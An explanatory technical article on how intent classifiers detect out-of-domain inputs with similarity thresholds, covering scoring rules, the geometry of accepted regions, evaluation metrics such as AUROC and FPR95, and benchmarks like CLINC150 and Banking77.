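# Out-of-domain detection in intent classifiers by similarity thresholds: how it works and where it fails

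## What is out-of-domain detection, and why does an intent classifier need it?

An intent classifier is the part of a dialogue system that sorts what a user types or says into a fixed list of requests, such as "check my balance" or "transfer money". Out-of-domain detection identifies inputs that belong to none of those requests, so that the system can decline them, ask the user to rephrase or hand the conversation to a person. Many papers call such inputs "out-of-scope". A known input belongs to one of the requests in the classifier's training data.

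*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019), which introduced the CLINC150 benchmark, illustrates the problem with a personal-finance assistant. A user asks about an account balance, and the assistant gives it. The user then asks for something the assistant doesn't support, but the classifier assigns the request to a supported intent anyway, and the user gets an irrelevant reply. When the user makes another unsupported request, the classifier flags it and the assistant gives a fallback reply.

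Larson and colleagues regard unsupported requests as inevitable, since most users have only a rough idea of what an assistant can do. They say that detecting these requests keeps the system from doing the wrong thing and shows developers what users wanted but could not get, which helps them choose what to build next.

### How a sentence becomes a vector

An utterance is what a user types or says, and an intent is the request behind it. Many utterances can express the same intent. In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020), Zhang, Xu and Lin put "Can you get me a table at Steve's?" and "Schedule me a table at Red Lobster" under restaurant reservation, although neither contains the word "restaurant" or "reservation". "Look up the calories in an apple" doesn't fit any intent on their list.

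Matching words works poorly on sentences like these, so many systems pass the text through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues use BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, which produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). They average those vectors and pass the average through one more layer of the network to get an embedding of the whole sentence.

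BERT and similar models compute each token's vector from the words on both sides of it, while models built to generate text use only the words before it. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that sends each prompt to one of several language models, argues that using the words on both sides makes BERT-style models better suited to classification.

With texts as vectors, a program can measure how alike two of them are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

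cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For a stored example at (3, 4) and a new input at (4, 3), the products add up to 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An input at (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3) but is twice as long. It also scores 0.96, because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. An input at (−4, 3) is at right angles to the example and scores 0.

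### Why an ordinary classifier always picks something

A standard intent classifier does not compare the input with stored examples. Its last layer computes one raw number for each intent, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into percentages:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the logit for intent k, and K is the number of intents. Suppose a banking classifier has three intents (check balance, transfer money, report a lost card), and a user asks how many calories are in an apple. The logits are −3.0, −4.5 and −6.0, all low, which seems right because no intent fits. Their exponentials are about 0.0498, 0.0111 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their sum gives 78.6% for "check balance", 17.5% for "transfer money" and 3.9% for "report a lost card", so the classifier returns "check balance".

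Adding 10 to every logit gives 7.0, 5.5 and 4.0, which a plain question about a balance might produce, yet the percentages stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the output loses any information about a poor fit that their overall level might have carried. The percentages must also add up to 100% across the known intents.

Developers can still treat a low top percentage as a warning sign, but an out-of-domain input may not produce one, as the apple question shows. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the general point that uncertain inputs differ from unknown ones, and that a model can classify an unknown input with complete confidence.

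Adding an intent called "none of these" and training it on out-of-domain examples is a partial solution. In *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (spoken language understanding), Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) doubt that anyone can collect a representative set of examples, because people can combine words into endless requests. A classifier trained on an arbitrary sample of them may learn that sample and miss the rest. Larson and colleagues found that extra examples tend to help but are expensive and hard to produce. Much of the research is therefore on methods that train only on known inputs.

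### Closed sets, open sets and open space risk

Ordinary classifiers perform closed-set classification, which assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. Open-set classification assumes that some inputs will come from classes absent from training, so "unknown" has to be a possible answer. Shen and colleagues define the open-set problem for intents in terms of probability distributions. The training utterances all come from one distribution, and the system must name the intent of any new utterance from that distribution and flag any utterance from a different one.

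The formal treatment came from computer vision. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, wanted a recogniser that could pick out a few kinds of object in a world full of others. They borrowed a line from two earlier researchers, who had adapted Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way." They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

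Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a classifier has three intents and its users only ever make those three kinds of request, its openness is 0. If users make 12 kinds of request in all, openness is about 37%, and with 97 kinds it is about 76%. Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained real-world problem, which surely includes an assistant with an open text box.

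The main idea is open space risk, the risk that a classifier assigns a known class to an input far from its training data. For example, a support vector machine learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a flat boundary between the classes, with as wide a gap as possible on either side. It labels everything on the dog side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon, a class absent from training, falls on the dog side, far from the frogs and birds, and is labeled a dog because the boundary separates the known classes but doesn't limit how far the dog region extends.

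Scheirer and colleagues call that empty space, the region far from known data, open space. They define the risk as the share of the accepted region that lies in it:

R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O, divided by ∫ f(x) dx over S

The function f is 1 wherever the classifier accepts and 0 elsewhere, O is the accepted open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. In two dimensions, let S be a disc of radius 10 and let the training examples of dogs fill a disc of radius 1. A straight boundary through the middle of S accepts half of it, an area of 50π, of which π is near a dog, so the open space risk is 98%. A circle of radius 2 around the dogs accepts an area of 4π and reduces the risk to 75%. A circle of radius 0.8 reduces it to zero but rejects some of the training examples.

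That last error is empirical risk, which counts mistakes on the training data. Open-set recognition means finding the classifier that minimises open space risk plus a weighted amount of empirical risk. Every method for rejecting out-of-domain inputs has to balance these two risks, even if it never computes either.

The ratio would rarely be useful to compute, because volume grows so quickly with radius in many dimensions. In ten dimensions, a ball with twice the necessary radius is 99.9% open space. Scheirer and colleagues offer the ratio as only one theoretical possibility. It still helps show that a boundary between known classes gives little information about inputs that resemble none of them.

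### From images to text

Scheirer and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the machine accepts only the slab between the two. Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, took up the problem for documents and objected that the slab is still unbounded. They instead put a ball around the centre of each class and assigned any document outside every ball to an extra class, "reject".

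To get spherical boundaries, Fei and Liu changed the classifier's input from a document's words to a few numbers that measure how similar the document is to the centre of a class. A boundary drawn on those similarities corresponds to a roughly spherical one in the original space. They tested this on newsgroup posts and Amazon reviews, holding back some topics from training, and it gave the best results in 23 of 28 settings.

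When trained on two topics and tested on ten, the system accepted far too many documents on unknown topics. The size of each ball depends on how far away the other training topics are, so distant topics leave it too large. When the system was trained on posts about the X Window System and motorcycles, it rejected only 17% of the documents on unknown topics. When the second topic was Microsoft Windows, which is much closer to the first, it rejected 51%. A bounded region therefore doesn't guarantee good rejection by itself, because the boundary can be in the wrong place.

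Zhang and colleagues applied the ball-shaped region to intent classification, using BERT embeddings instead of word counts. Cosine similarity gives a related shape. Because it ignores the length of an embedding, the inputs similar enough to an example form a cone around that example's direction, or a round patch if the system first scales all embeddings to length 1.

### Near and far inputs, and two kinds of error

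Out-of-domain inputs can be near or far, depending on how much they resemble the known ones. Near inputs share the subject matter of the known intents but ask for something unsupported. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, describe them as queries from the same domain. If a banking assistant can report balances and transfer money but has no function for card limits, "Can I raise the limit on my credit card?" is a near input. Far inputs are about an unrelated subject. For the same assistant, one example is "How are my sports teams doing", an out-of-scope query that Larson and colleagues collected.

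Whether an input is out-of-domain, and whether it is near or far, depends on the classifier's list of intents. The card question would be far out-of-domain for a music player, and it would stop being out-of-domain for the bank once the developers added an intent for it. There is also no sharp line between near and far.

A detector can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, the system treats an out-of-domain input as a known intent. The assistant might give an account balance to the customer who asked about a card limit or, worse, start a transfer. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) gives the risk of incorrect actions as the reason for rejecting such requests. In a false rejection, the system rejects an input that belongs to a known intent. A customer might ask for a transfer in unusual words and be told that the assistant cannot help, although it can.

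Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance the more serious error because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback reply at least prompts another try or explains what the system covers. That seems right for a single exchange, but it is less obvious for a service that turns people away day after day, because a customer who hears "I can't help with that" about something the bank does offer may not try again. How serious each error is depends on what the system does after it accepts or rejects a request.

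### Where these detectors run

Customer service is the most familiar setting. One of the standard datasets that Zhang and colleagues use contains 13,083 customer-service queries to a bank, sorted into 77 intents. Shen and colleagues at Samsung were concerned with voice assistants, whose users speak in personal expressions and new vocabulary, and ask for skills that nobody designed. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, still call it a key challenge for dialogue systems.

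A newer use is in routers, programs that sit in front of several language models or tools and decide which should handle a prompt. Many routers do this with embeddings. In the system that Liu and colleagues describe, a developer writes a few reference texts for a rule and sets a minimum similarity. The rule matches if the prompt's cosine similarity to at least one of those texts reaches the minimum. In June, vLLM (2026), the open-source project behind the system, published a sample configuration with rules like those a help desk might use. Its technical support rule has the reference texts "installation guide" and "troubleshooting steps" and a minimum of 0.75, and its account management rule has a minimum of 0.72.

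Rejection can have milder consequences in a router than in a chatbot. The model gateway described in API7's *semantic routing* documentation sends a prompt that matches no route to a default model, so a false rejection may do little more than give the user a less suitable answer.

Some routers no longer reject any query unless the developer sets a threshold. The software company Aurelio AI publishes a popular library, also called Semantic Router, and released *semantic-router 1.2.0* (2026) on November 22. Older versions of the library supplied a minimum similarity with every encoder. Aurelio AI's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0* illustrates the change with a router that has no route for the question "what's the capital of australia?". The old version returned no route, while the new one returns the closest route, however weak the match, until the developer sets a threshold. Aurelio AI calls this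 the change most likely to surprise people, and advises anyone whose product relies on a fallback to set a threshold before release.

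## How does a similarity threshold accept or reject an input?

Before the classifier goes live, a developer collects example utterances for every intent, runs them through the encoder and stores each embedding with the name of its intent. When a new input arrives, the program runs it through the same encoder and computes its cosine similarity to the stored examples. It reduces those similarities to one score per intent and compares the highest score with the threshold, which the developer has set. If the score reaches the threshold, the program accepts the input and returns the intent with that score; otherwise, it rejects the input as out-of-domain.

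```
before launch:
    for each example text t of intent y:
        store unit(encode(t)) under y

for each new input q:
    v = unit(encode(q))
    for each intent y:
        sims = dot(v, e) for every e stored under y
        score[y] = reduce(sims)
    best = the intent with the highest score
    if score[best] >= threshold: return best
    otherwise: return "out-of-domain"
```

Here `unit` divides a vector by its length, so the dot product of two vectors is also their cosine similarity.

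*Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (Tageldien, Selim and Sboui, 2026) describes a system of this kind for people who run mobile networks. The system stores 900 example requests for 22 intents, such as activating a configuration or retrieving performance data. It gives a new request the intent of the most similar stored example if the similarity is above the threshold. Otherwise, it returns "Not Found".

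The final comparison with the threshold also works for scores other than similarities. *Using Meta-Knowledge Mined from Identifiers to Improve Intent Recognition in Neuro-Symbolic Algorithms* (2020) applies the same rule to both softmax probabilities and similarities. Larson and colleagues used the rule on probabilities and noted that it suits any model that produces them.

When intents have different thresholds, the result can depend on whether a program applies the thresholds before or after it picks the highest-scoring intent. API7's gateway first checks each route against its own threshold, then picks the highest-scoring route among those that pass. Its sample configuration requires a score of 0.8 for legal questions and 0.75 for translation. Suppose a prompt scores 0.78 for legal and 0.76 for translation. The gateway sends it to the translation model, because only the translation score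 meets its threshold. A program that picked the highest-scoring route first would choose legal and then reject the prompt. If every intent has the same threshold, both orders always give the same result.

### Three ways to get one score per intent

The simplest score is the input's similarity to the intent's nearest example. *BED* (Owen, Ahmed and Kumar, 2023) compares the input with every training utterance and keeps the highest similarity. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) also tests the highest cosine similarity as a score, but compares the input with a validation set, which is labelled data that developers keep out of training.

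The centroid rule averages the embeddings of an intent's examples into one vector, the centroid, and scores an input by its cosine similarity to that vector. *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses centroids and is designed for services like IBM's Watson Assistant, where a chatbot's builder may supply fewer than 20 examples per intent.

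The third option is to average the similarities to the k closest examples, where k is a small number that the developer picks. Software libraries usually offer a choice of rules. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) lists the maximum and the mean among its options. Redis' *Semantic Router* can take the average, minimum or sum of distances instead of similarities. A smaller distance means a closer match, so its minimum is the nearest-example rule and its threshold is an upper limit.

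The choice of scoring rule can change the decision, as a case in two dimensions shows. Suppose an intent has three examples, at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and a new input lies at 60 degrees. The angles between the input and the examples are 60, 40 and 20 degrees, so the similarities are 0.50, 0.77 and 0.94. The nearest-example score is therefore 0.94, and the average over all three examples is 0.74. The centroid points along 20 degrees, which is 40 degrees from the input, so the centroid score is 0.77. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the input under the nearest-example rule and rejects it under the other two.

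The two lower scores are close because they are related. When every embedding has length 1, the average of an input's similarities to all n examples of an intent is

(1/n) · [q · e(1) + … + q · e(n)] = q · c = ‖c‖ cos(q, c)

where q is the input, e(1) to e(n) are the examples and c is their centroid. The average is thus the centroid score multiplied by the centroid's length. That length is 1 if all the examples point the same way, and it falls as they spread out. Here it is 0.96, and 0.96 × 0.77 gives 0.74.

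A program can pick the k closest examples within each intent, or pick the k closest from the whole collection and then group them by intent. In the second design, if k is five and only one of those five examples belongs to an intent, that intent's average is simply its nearest example's similarity. Aurelio's *semantic_router.routers.base*, a reference page for the company's routing library, documents defaults of five matches and the mean, along with a function that groups retrieved matches by route.

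### The shape of the accepted region

An embedding of length 1 is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The points whose cosine similarity to a given vector is at least the threshold t form a cap on that sphere. The edge of the cap is at an angle of arccos(t) from its centre, which is 36.9 degrees for a threshold of 0.8 and 25.8 degrees for 0.9.

Under the nearest-example rule, an input reaches the threshold if it falls inside the cap around any of the intent's examples. Together, these caps can form a long or bent region, or several separate regions. The centroid rule gives a single cap, however many examples there are. Averaging the similarities to the closest k examples gives one cap for every group of k examples. Each cap is centred on its group's average direction, and it is smaller when the group is more spread out.

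The caps of two intents can overlap, and an input in the overlap is assigned to the intent with the higher score. With a single threshold, this choice does not affect rejection, because an input inside any cap is accepted.

Adding an example changes the region differently under each rule. In two dimensions, a cap is a range of angles. The table gives the range that a threshold of 0.8 accepts before and after the developer adds a fourth example at 60 degrees.

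| Rule | Accepted with examples at 0°, 20° and 40° | Accepted after adding one at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | −37° to 77° | −37° to 97° |
| Centroid | −17° to 57° | −7° to 67° |
| Average over the closest three | −14° to 54° | −14° to 74° |
| Average over all examples | −14° to 54° | 0° to 60° |

Under the nearest-example rule, a new example can enlarge the region but never shrink it. The same is true of the average over the closest k if the intent already had at least k examples. The centroid's cap stays the same size but moves, gaining ten degrees at one end and losing ten at the other. The system used to accept an input at −10 degrees, but now scores it 0.77 and rejects it. A developer who adds an example to fix one false rejection can therefore cause another. With the average over all examples, the region both moves and shrinks, because the examples are more spread out.

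Each additional example usually moves a centroid less than the one before. When Tan and colleagues tested their method on Amazon reviews, increasing the examples per label from 5 to 100 lowered the error rate only from 25.1% to 24.1%. They measured the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent.

Some systems use Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, instead of cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1 the choice makes no difference to the ranking. Expanding the square gives

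‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the distance always falls as the cosine rises, and the nearest example by one measure is the nearest by the other. A minimum cosine of 0.8 is the same rule as a maximum squared distance of 0.4, or a distance of about 0.63. The equation fails if the embeddings keep their original lengths. It also fails for a centroid, which is usually shorter than 1, unless the program rescales it.

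### One wrong label, or two ways of asking

Under the nearest-example rule, a single mislabeled example can make the system accept inputs it should reject. Suppose a banking assistant cannot change card limits, but someone has filed "Can I raise the limit on my credit card?" under "transfer money". The system will treat close rewordings of that question as transfers, even if every other example of the intent is correct.

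Suppose an intent has 20 correct examples at 0 degrees and one mislabelled example at 90 degrees. An input at 85 degrees has a nearest-example score of 0.996. The mislabelled example shifts the centroid by only 2.9 degrees, so the centroid score is 0.14. The average over the closest three examples is 0.39. At any ordinary threshold, only the nearest-example rule accepts the input.

If an example of "check my balance" is filed under "transfer money", some customers will get the wrong intent. But if all intents share one threshold, the system still accepts exactly the same inputs, because acceptance depends on how similar an input is to an example, regardless of the example's label. Adding an out-of-domain text to the collection does change what the system accepts, because it will now accept inputs similar to that text when it should reject them.

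*On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) proves a related result for ordinary classification with two classes, where random errors have flipped some of the training labels. When errors are equally likely in both classes, a majority vote among the k nearest examples approaches the best possible accuracy as fast as it would with clean labels. A classifier that uses only the single nearest example never reaches that accuracy, however much data it has. The proof covers voting between two classes, not rejection by a threshold, and real labelling mistakes are rarely random. But the result supports the same advice against trusting a single example when labels are unreliable.

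Centroids work poorly for intents that people phrase in several distinct ways. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of "why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment", which share almost no words but both belong to billing. Suppose an encoder placed half of an intent's training examples at 0 degrees and the other half at 100. The centroid would point along 50 degrees, and every example would score 0.64 against it. A threshold of 0.8 would reject all of these examples but accept an input at 50 degrees that resembles none of them.

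*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* argues in general terms that forcing an intent into one compact region risks both false rejections and false acceptances. It instead gives each intent several centroids, though none of its experiments changes only the number of centroids.

Averaging over the closest k examples handles both problems if each way of asking has at least k examples. With fewer, the average can be badly wrong. For example, if an intent has one example at 100 degrees and all the rest at 0, an input that repeats the first one word for word gets an average of 0.22 over the closest three and is rejected. The nearest-example rule would give it 1. The nearest-example rule seems better for a small collection that someone has checked by hand, while averaging makes more sense for a large one taken from chat logs.

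A better encoder makes the choice less important, because it places different wordings of a request closer together. Tageldien and colleagues trained two encoders on pairs of requests with the same intent, raising the similarity within each pair relative to the other requests in the batch. They tested both encoders on 200 newly worded requests, using the nearest-example rule. Training raised accuracy from 12% to 80.5% with the smaller encoder, MiniLM, and from 28% to 86% with the larger one, MPNet. Before training, the system with MiniLM wrongly rejected a third of the test requests for one intent, answering "Not Found". They call the 200 requests "out-of-distribution", but all of them belong to known intents, so the test doesn't measure how well the system rejects out-of-domain requests.

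### What happens after a rejection

A rejection means only that no intent scored high enough, and the developer has to decide what the system does next. The simplest response is a fixed fallback reply. If the best score just missed the threshold, it may work better to ask the user to choose from the top two or three intents, which the program has already ranked. This takes one extra turn, but a customer who asked for a transfer in unusual words could then pick "transfer money". Passing the conversation to a human agent can also help customers whose request isn't on the list, but it takes up staff time.

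The system can also pass a rejected input to another model. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models that handle other tasks, and routers often use a larger, general-purpose model. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) describes a router that compares each student's question with a library of entries. If no entry scores above 0.82, the router logs that nothing matched and chooses a model based on the question's length and estimated complexity.

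*KumbhDoot* (2026) describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings that checks each message against a list of emergency phrases before it computes any similarity. A message that contains one of these phrases goes straight to a set of fixed rules, so its handling doesn't depend on a threshold.

### What it costs to run

For each input, the classifier runs the encoder once and searches the stored vectors once. KumbhDoot's assistant, for example, has about 520 examples of 26 intents in English, Hindi and Marathi, and computes all the similarities with one matrix-vector multiplication.

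Encoding the request takes nearly all the processing time. On an ordinary processor, Tageldien and colleagues measured 27.6 milliseconds to encode a request with MiniLM and 0.2 milliseconds to compare it with the stored examples. With MPNet, the figures were 177.7 and 0.5 milliseconds. A graphics processor cut MiniLM's total to about 5 milliseconds.

The search takes longer as the collection grows, but it needs little computation for a dataset the size of CLINC150, which has 15,000 training queries for its 150 intents. If each embedding has 384 numbers, as MiniLM's do, comparing an input with all of them takes about 5.8 million multiplications, and the vectors fill about 23 megabytes. With one centroid per intent, both figures are a hundred times smaller.

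Storing embeddings in advance reduces the computation needed for each input. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) proposes a slower comparison, in which BERT processes the input and an example together and estimates whether they share an intent. With 150 intents and ten examples of each, every input would require 1,500 runs of BERT. The paper reduces this number by using stored embeddings to find the few closest examples and running the slower comparison only on those.

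If the encoder runs on someone else's server, the embedding call can fail or take too long. API7's gateway then sends the prompt to the default model unless the developer has chosen otherwise, so an outage can look the same to the user as a rejection.

Adding an intent requires only new examples, not retraining, but someone has to keep the examples current and representative. Changing the encoder requires embedding every example again, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. API7's gateway re-embeds the examples automatically when the developer changes them or the encoder.

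## How is out-of-domain behaviour measured?

Some measures of a detector depend only on the order of the scores it gives to test inputs, so they need no threshold. Others count right and wrong decisions at one threshold. The example below illustrates all of these measures with ten inputs to the banking assistant, which has the same three intents as before. Four of the inputs belong to none of those intents.

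| Input | True intent | Closest intent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's my balance? | check balance | check balance | 0.94 |
| Send $50 to Anna | transfer money | transfer money | 0.91 |
| I've lost my card | report a lost card | report a lost card | 0.88 |
| How much have I got left? | check balance | check balance | 0.85 |
| Can I raise the limit on my credit card? | none | report a lost card | 0.81 |
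| Move my whole balance to savings | transfer money | check balance | 0.78 |
| Cancel my recurring payment | none | transfer money | 0.74 |
| My wallet's gone | report a lost card | report a lost card | 0.70 |
| What's the exchange rate for euros? | none | check balance | 0.55 |
| How many calories are in an apple? | none | check balance | 0.31 |

### Measures that need no threshold

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of out-of-domain inputs accepted as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random out-of-domain one. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one known and one out-of-domain input, and the known input scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores would give about 50%.

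*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) added a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), because AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. To compute AUPR for known inputs, one works down from the highest score and, at each known input, calculates the share of inputs so far that are known. These shares are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6 and 6/8, which average 93.1%. Doing the same for out-of-domain inputs, starting from the lowest score, gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 85.4%. Random scores would give an AUPR roughly equal to the class's share of the test set, which here is 60% for known inputs and 40% for out-of-domain inputs.

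The third measure, usually written FPR95, is the rate of false acceptance when the threshold accepts at least 95% of known inputs. With only six known inputs, reaching 95% requires accepting all six. The threshold has to fall to 0.70, where it also accepts two of the four out-of-domain inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive when it calculates the false positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats known inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats out-of-domain inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-domain ones. Catching all four out-of-domain inputs in the table requires a threshold above 0.81, which also rejects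 two of the six known inputs, or 33%.

### Measures that need a threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.75. The system accepts six inputs, including the question about a card limit, and rejects four, including "My wallet's gone". Out-of-domain recall is the share of out-of-domain inputs that the system rejects, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Out-of-domain precision is the share of rejections that are correct, which is also 3 out of 4. F1 combines the two:

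F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an out-of-domain F1 of 75%.

Known accuracy is the share of known inputs that get the right intent. It is 4 out of 6, or 66.7%, because the system rejects one known input and assigns "Move my whole balance to savings" to "check balance". Overall accuracy counts both correct intents and correct rejections, and is 7 out of 10.

Known F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual intents. Here the scores are 80% for "check balance", 66.7% for "transfer money" and 50% for "report a lost card", which gives an average of 65.6%. The lost-card score is the lowest partly because the falsely accepted card-limit question lowers that intent's precision, so false acceptances reduce known F1 too. Misclassifying "Move my whole balance to savings" doesn't affect AUROC, AUPR or FPR95, which depend only on whether an input is known.

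Some of these metrics also depend on the ratio of known to out-of-domain inputs. If known inputs were ten times as common and had the same distribution of scores, AUROC, FPR95 and out-of-domain recall would stay the same. But there would be ten false rejections for every three correct ones. Out-of-domain precision would fall from 75% to 23%, F1 from 75% to 35%, and AUPR for out-of-domain inputs from 85.4% to 59.9%.

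### A perfect AUROC and a useless threshold

A detector can have perfect AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 and still fail because its threshold is badly chosen. Suppose every known input scores between 0.80 and 0.90 and every out-of-domain input between 0.60 and 0.70. AUROC and AUPR are both 100%, and FPR95 is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts every input, so out-of-domain recall is zero, and a threshold of 0.95 rejects every input, so known accuracy is zero. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 would separate the two groups perfectly, but AUROC doesn't show where that gap is. FPR95 does involve a threshold, but researchers find it from the scores of the test inputs, which a developer can't do before launch.

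The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) studied detection on an IBM platform for building virtual assistants. On messages from real chatbot users, it compared a separate classifier that only decides whether an input is known with a simpler rule that rejects an input when the intent classifier's top confidence is low. The separate classifier had the higher AUROC, 81.4% against 77.0%. Once a threshold was set, the simpler rule had higher out-of-domain recall (43.7% against 38.4%) and higher accuracy on known inputs (75.1% against 72.7%). Khosla and Gangadharaiah also found a gap between AUROC and accuracy.

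Developers can tune the threshold to suit the scores, but Qian and colleagues report that only a small fraction of chatbot designers on the platform try, and the rest keep the default of 0.2. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue that comparisons of detectors should take more account of the threshold. They propose a measure called the area under the threshold curve, which penalises a detector when its in-domain and out-of-domain scores are poorly separated, even if they are in the right order.

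AUROC is still useful for comparing encoders or scores before a threshold is chosen. For a system about to go live, out-of-domain recall and known accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance are more informative. They have to be reported together because moving the threshold can easily raise one while lowering the other.

### CLINC150: out-of-domain queries collected on purpose

All of these measures need out-of-domain test inputs. For CLINC150, Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write queries. The dataset has 22,500 in-domain queries, 150 for each of its 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-domain ones. Some of the 1,200 came from workers who tried to write a query for one of the intents but wrote one that fitted none. Others came from prompts aimed at out-of-domain topics, drawn from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from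 these prompts were out-of-domain, so collecting out-of-domain queries required people who knew all 150 intents well.

The out-of-domain queries resemble the known ones in style and often in topic, which makes the test harder than one with random sentences. The test still differs a good deal from real use, because the queries came from crowd workers who imagined talking to an assistant rather than from customers with a problem. The team also put all the text in lower case, removed final punctuation and replaced duplicates. Out-of-domain queries make up 1,000 of the 5,500 test queries, or 18%, but that share reflects how many the team collected, not how often users make such requests.

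The table shows the 2019 results of Larson and colleagues, who put a threshold on each model's top probability. These results are now mostly of historical interest. "Reduced" means 50 training queries per intent instead of 100, and "uneven" means between 25 and 100.

| Model | Known accuracy, full data | Out-of-domain recall, full data | Recall, reduced data | Recall, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
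| BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 93.4% | 49.1% | 32.4% | 13.3% |
| Rasa, a chatbot platform | 90.9% | 31.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| FastText, averaged embeddings of words and phrases | 88.6% | 28.3% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 88.2% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

BERT classified almost every in-domain query correctly but accepted 477 of the 1,000 out-of-domain ones. Several weaker models had erratic recall when they had less data, and two of them rejected no out-of-domain queries in one setting.

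The way the team chose the threshold may explain part of this. They took the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-domain as one more intent. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation queries (3%) were out-of-domain, compared with 18% in the test set, so a threshold that rejects almost nothing can get the best validation score.

Larson and colleagues also tried adding a 151st intent trained on out-of-domain queries. BERT's recall was 40.3% with 100 such queries and 59.2% with 250. The highest recall in any of their experiments was 66.0%, from Rasa with 250.

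### Hiding some of the intents

Most intent datasets have no out-of-domain queries, so researchers train the classifier on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treat test inputs from the remaining intents as out-of-domain. Rashwan and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds. Apart from CLINC150, the usual datasets are Banking77, which contains customer-service queries to a bank, and StackOverflow, which has 20,000 short technical texts in 20 classes.

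Hiding some of a dataset's intents during training requires no new data, and on Banking77 it produces near out-of-domain inputs, which resemble the supported intents. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced Banking77, describes the dataset's intents as fine-grained and in some cases partly overlapping. Larson and colleagues object that hidden intents form a small set of coherent topics, whereas real users ask for all sorts of things. Every hidden intent is also one that a developer thought worth supporting, so the test misses jokes, half-finished sentences and requests that nobody planned for.

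The proportion of hidden intents has a large effect on the scores. When 25% of Banking77's intents are known, 2,320 of its 3,080 test inputs are out-of-domain. A program that rejected everything would have a precision of 75.3% and a recall of 100%, for an out-of-domain F1 of 85.9%. Rashwan and colleagues list an out-of-domain F1 of 85.1% for the learned boundaries of Zhang and colleagues. Out-of-domain F1 alone would therefore rank this method below the program, although the method is more useful because its F1 on known intents is 70.9% and the program's would be zero.

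Published tables usually show out-of-domain F1 falling as more intents become known. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the share of out-of-domain inputs falls too. When 75% of the intents are known, rejecting every input gives an out-of-domain F1 of only about 40%. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* attributes the fall to growing overlap in meaning between known and out-of-domain inputs, which may also contribute.

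### Results from 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on CLINC150's known queries has little room left to rise. In *DeepOpen*, Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026) reported 98.02% from four classifiers combined and listed an older system at 98.45%. They tested only on known queries and warned that such a result doesn't establish how a system handles out-of-domain ones.

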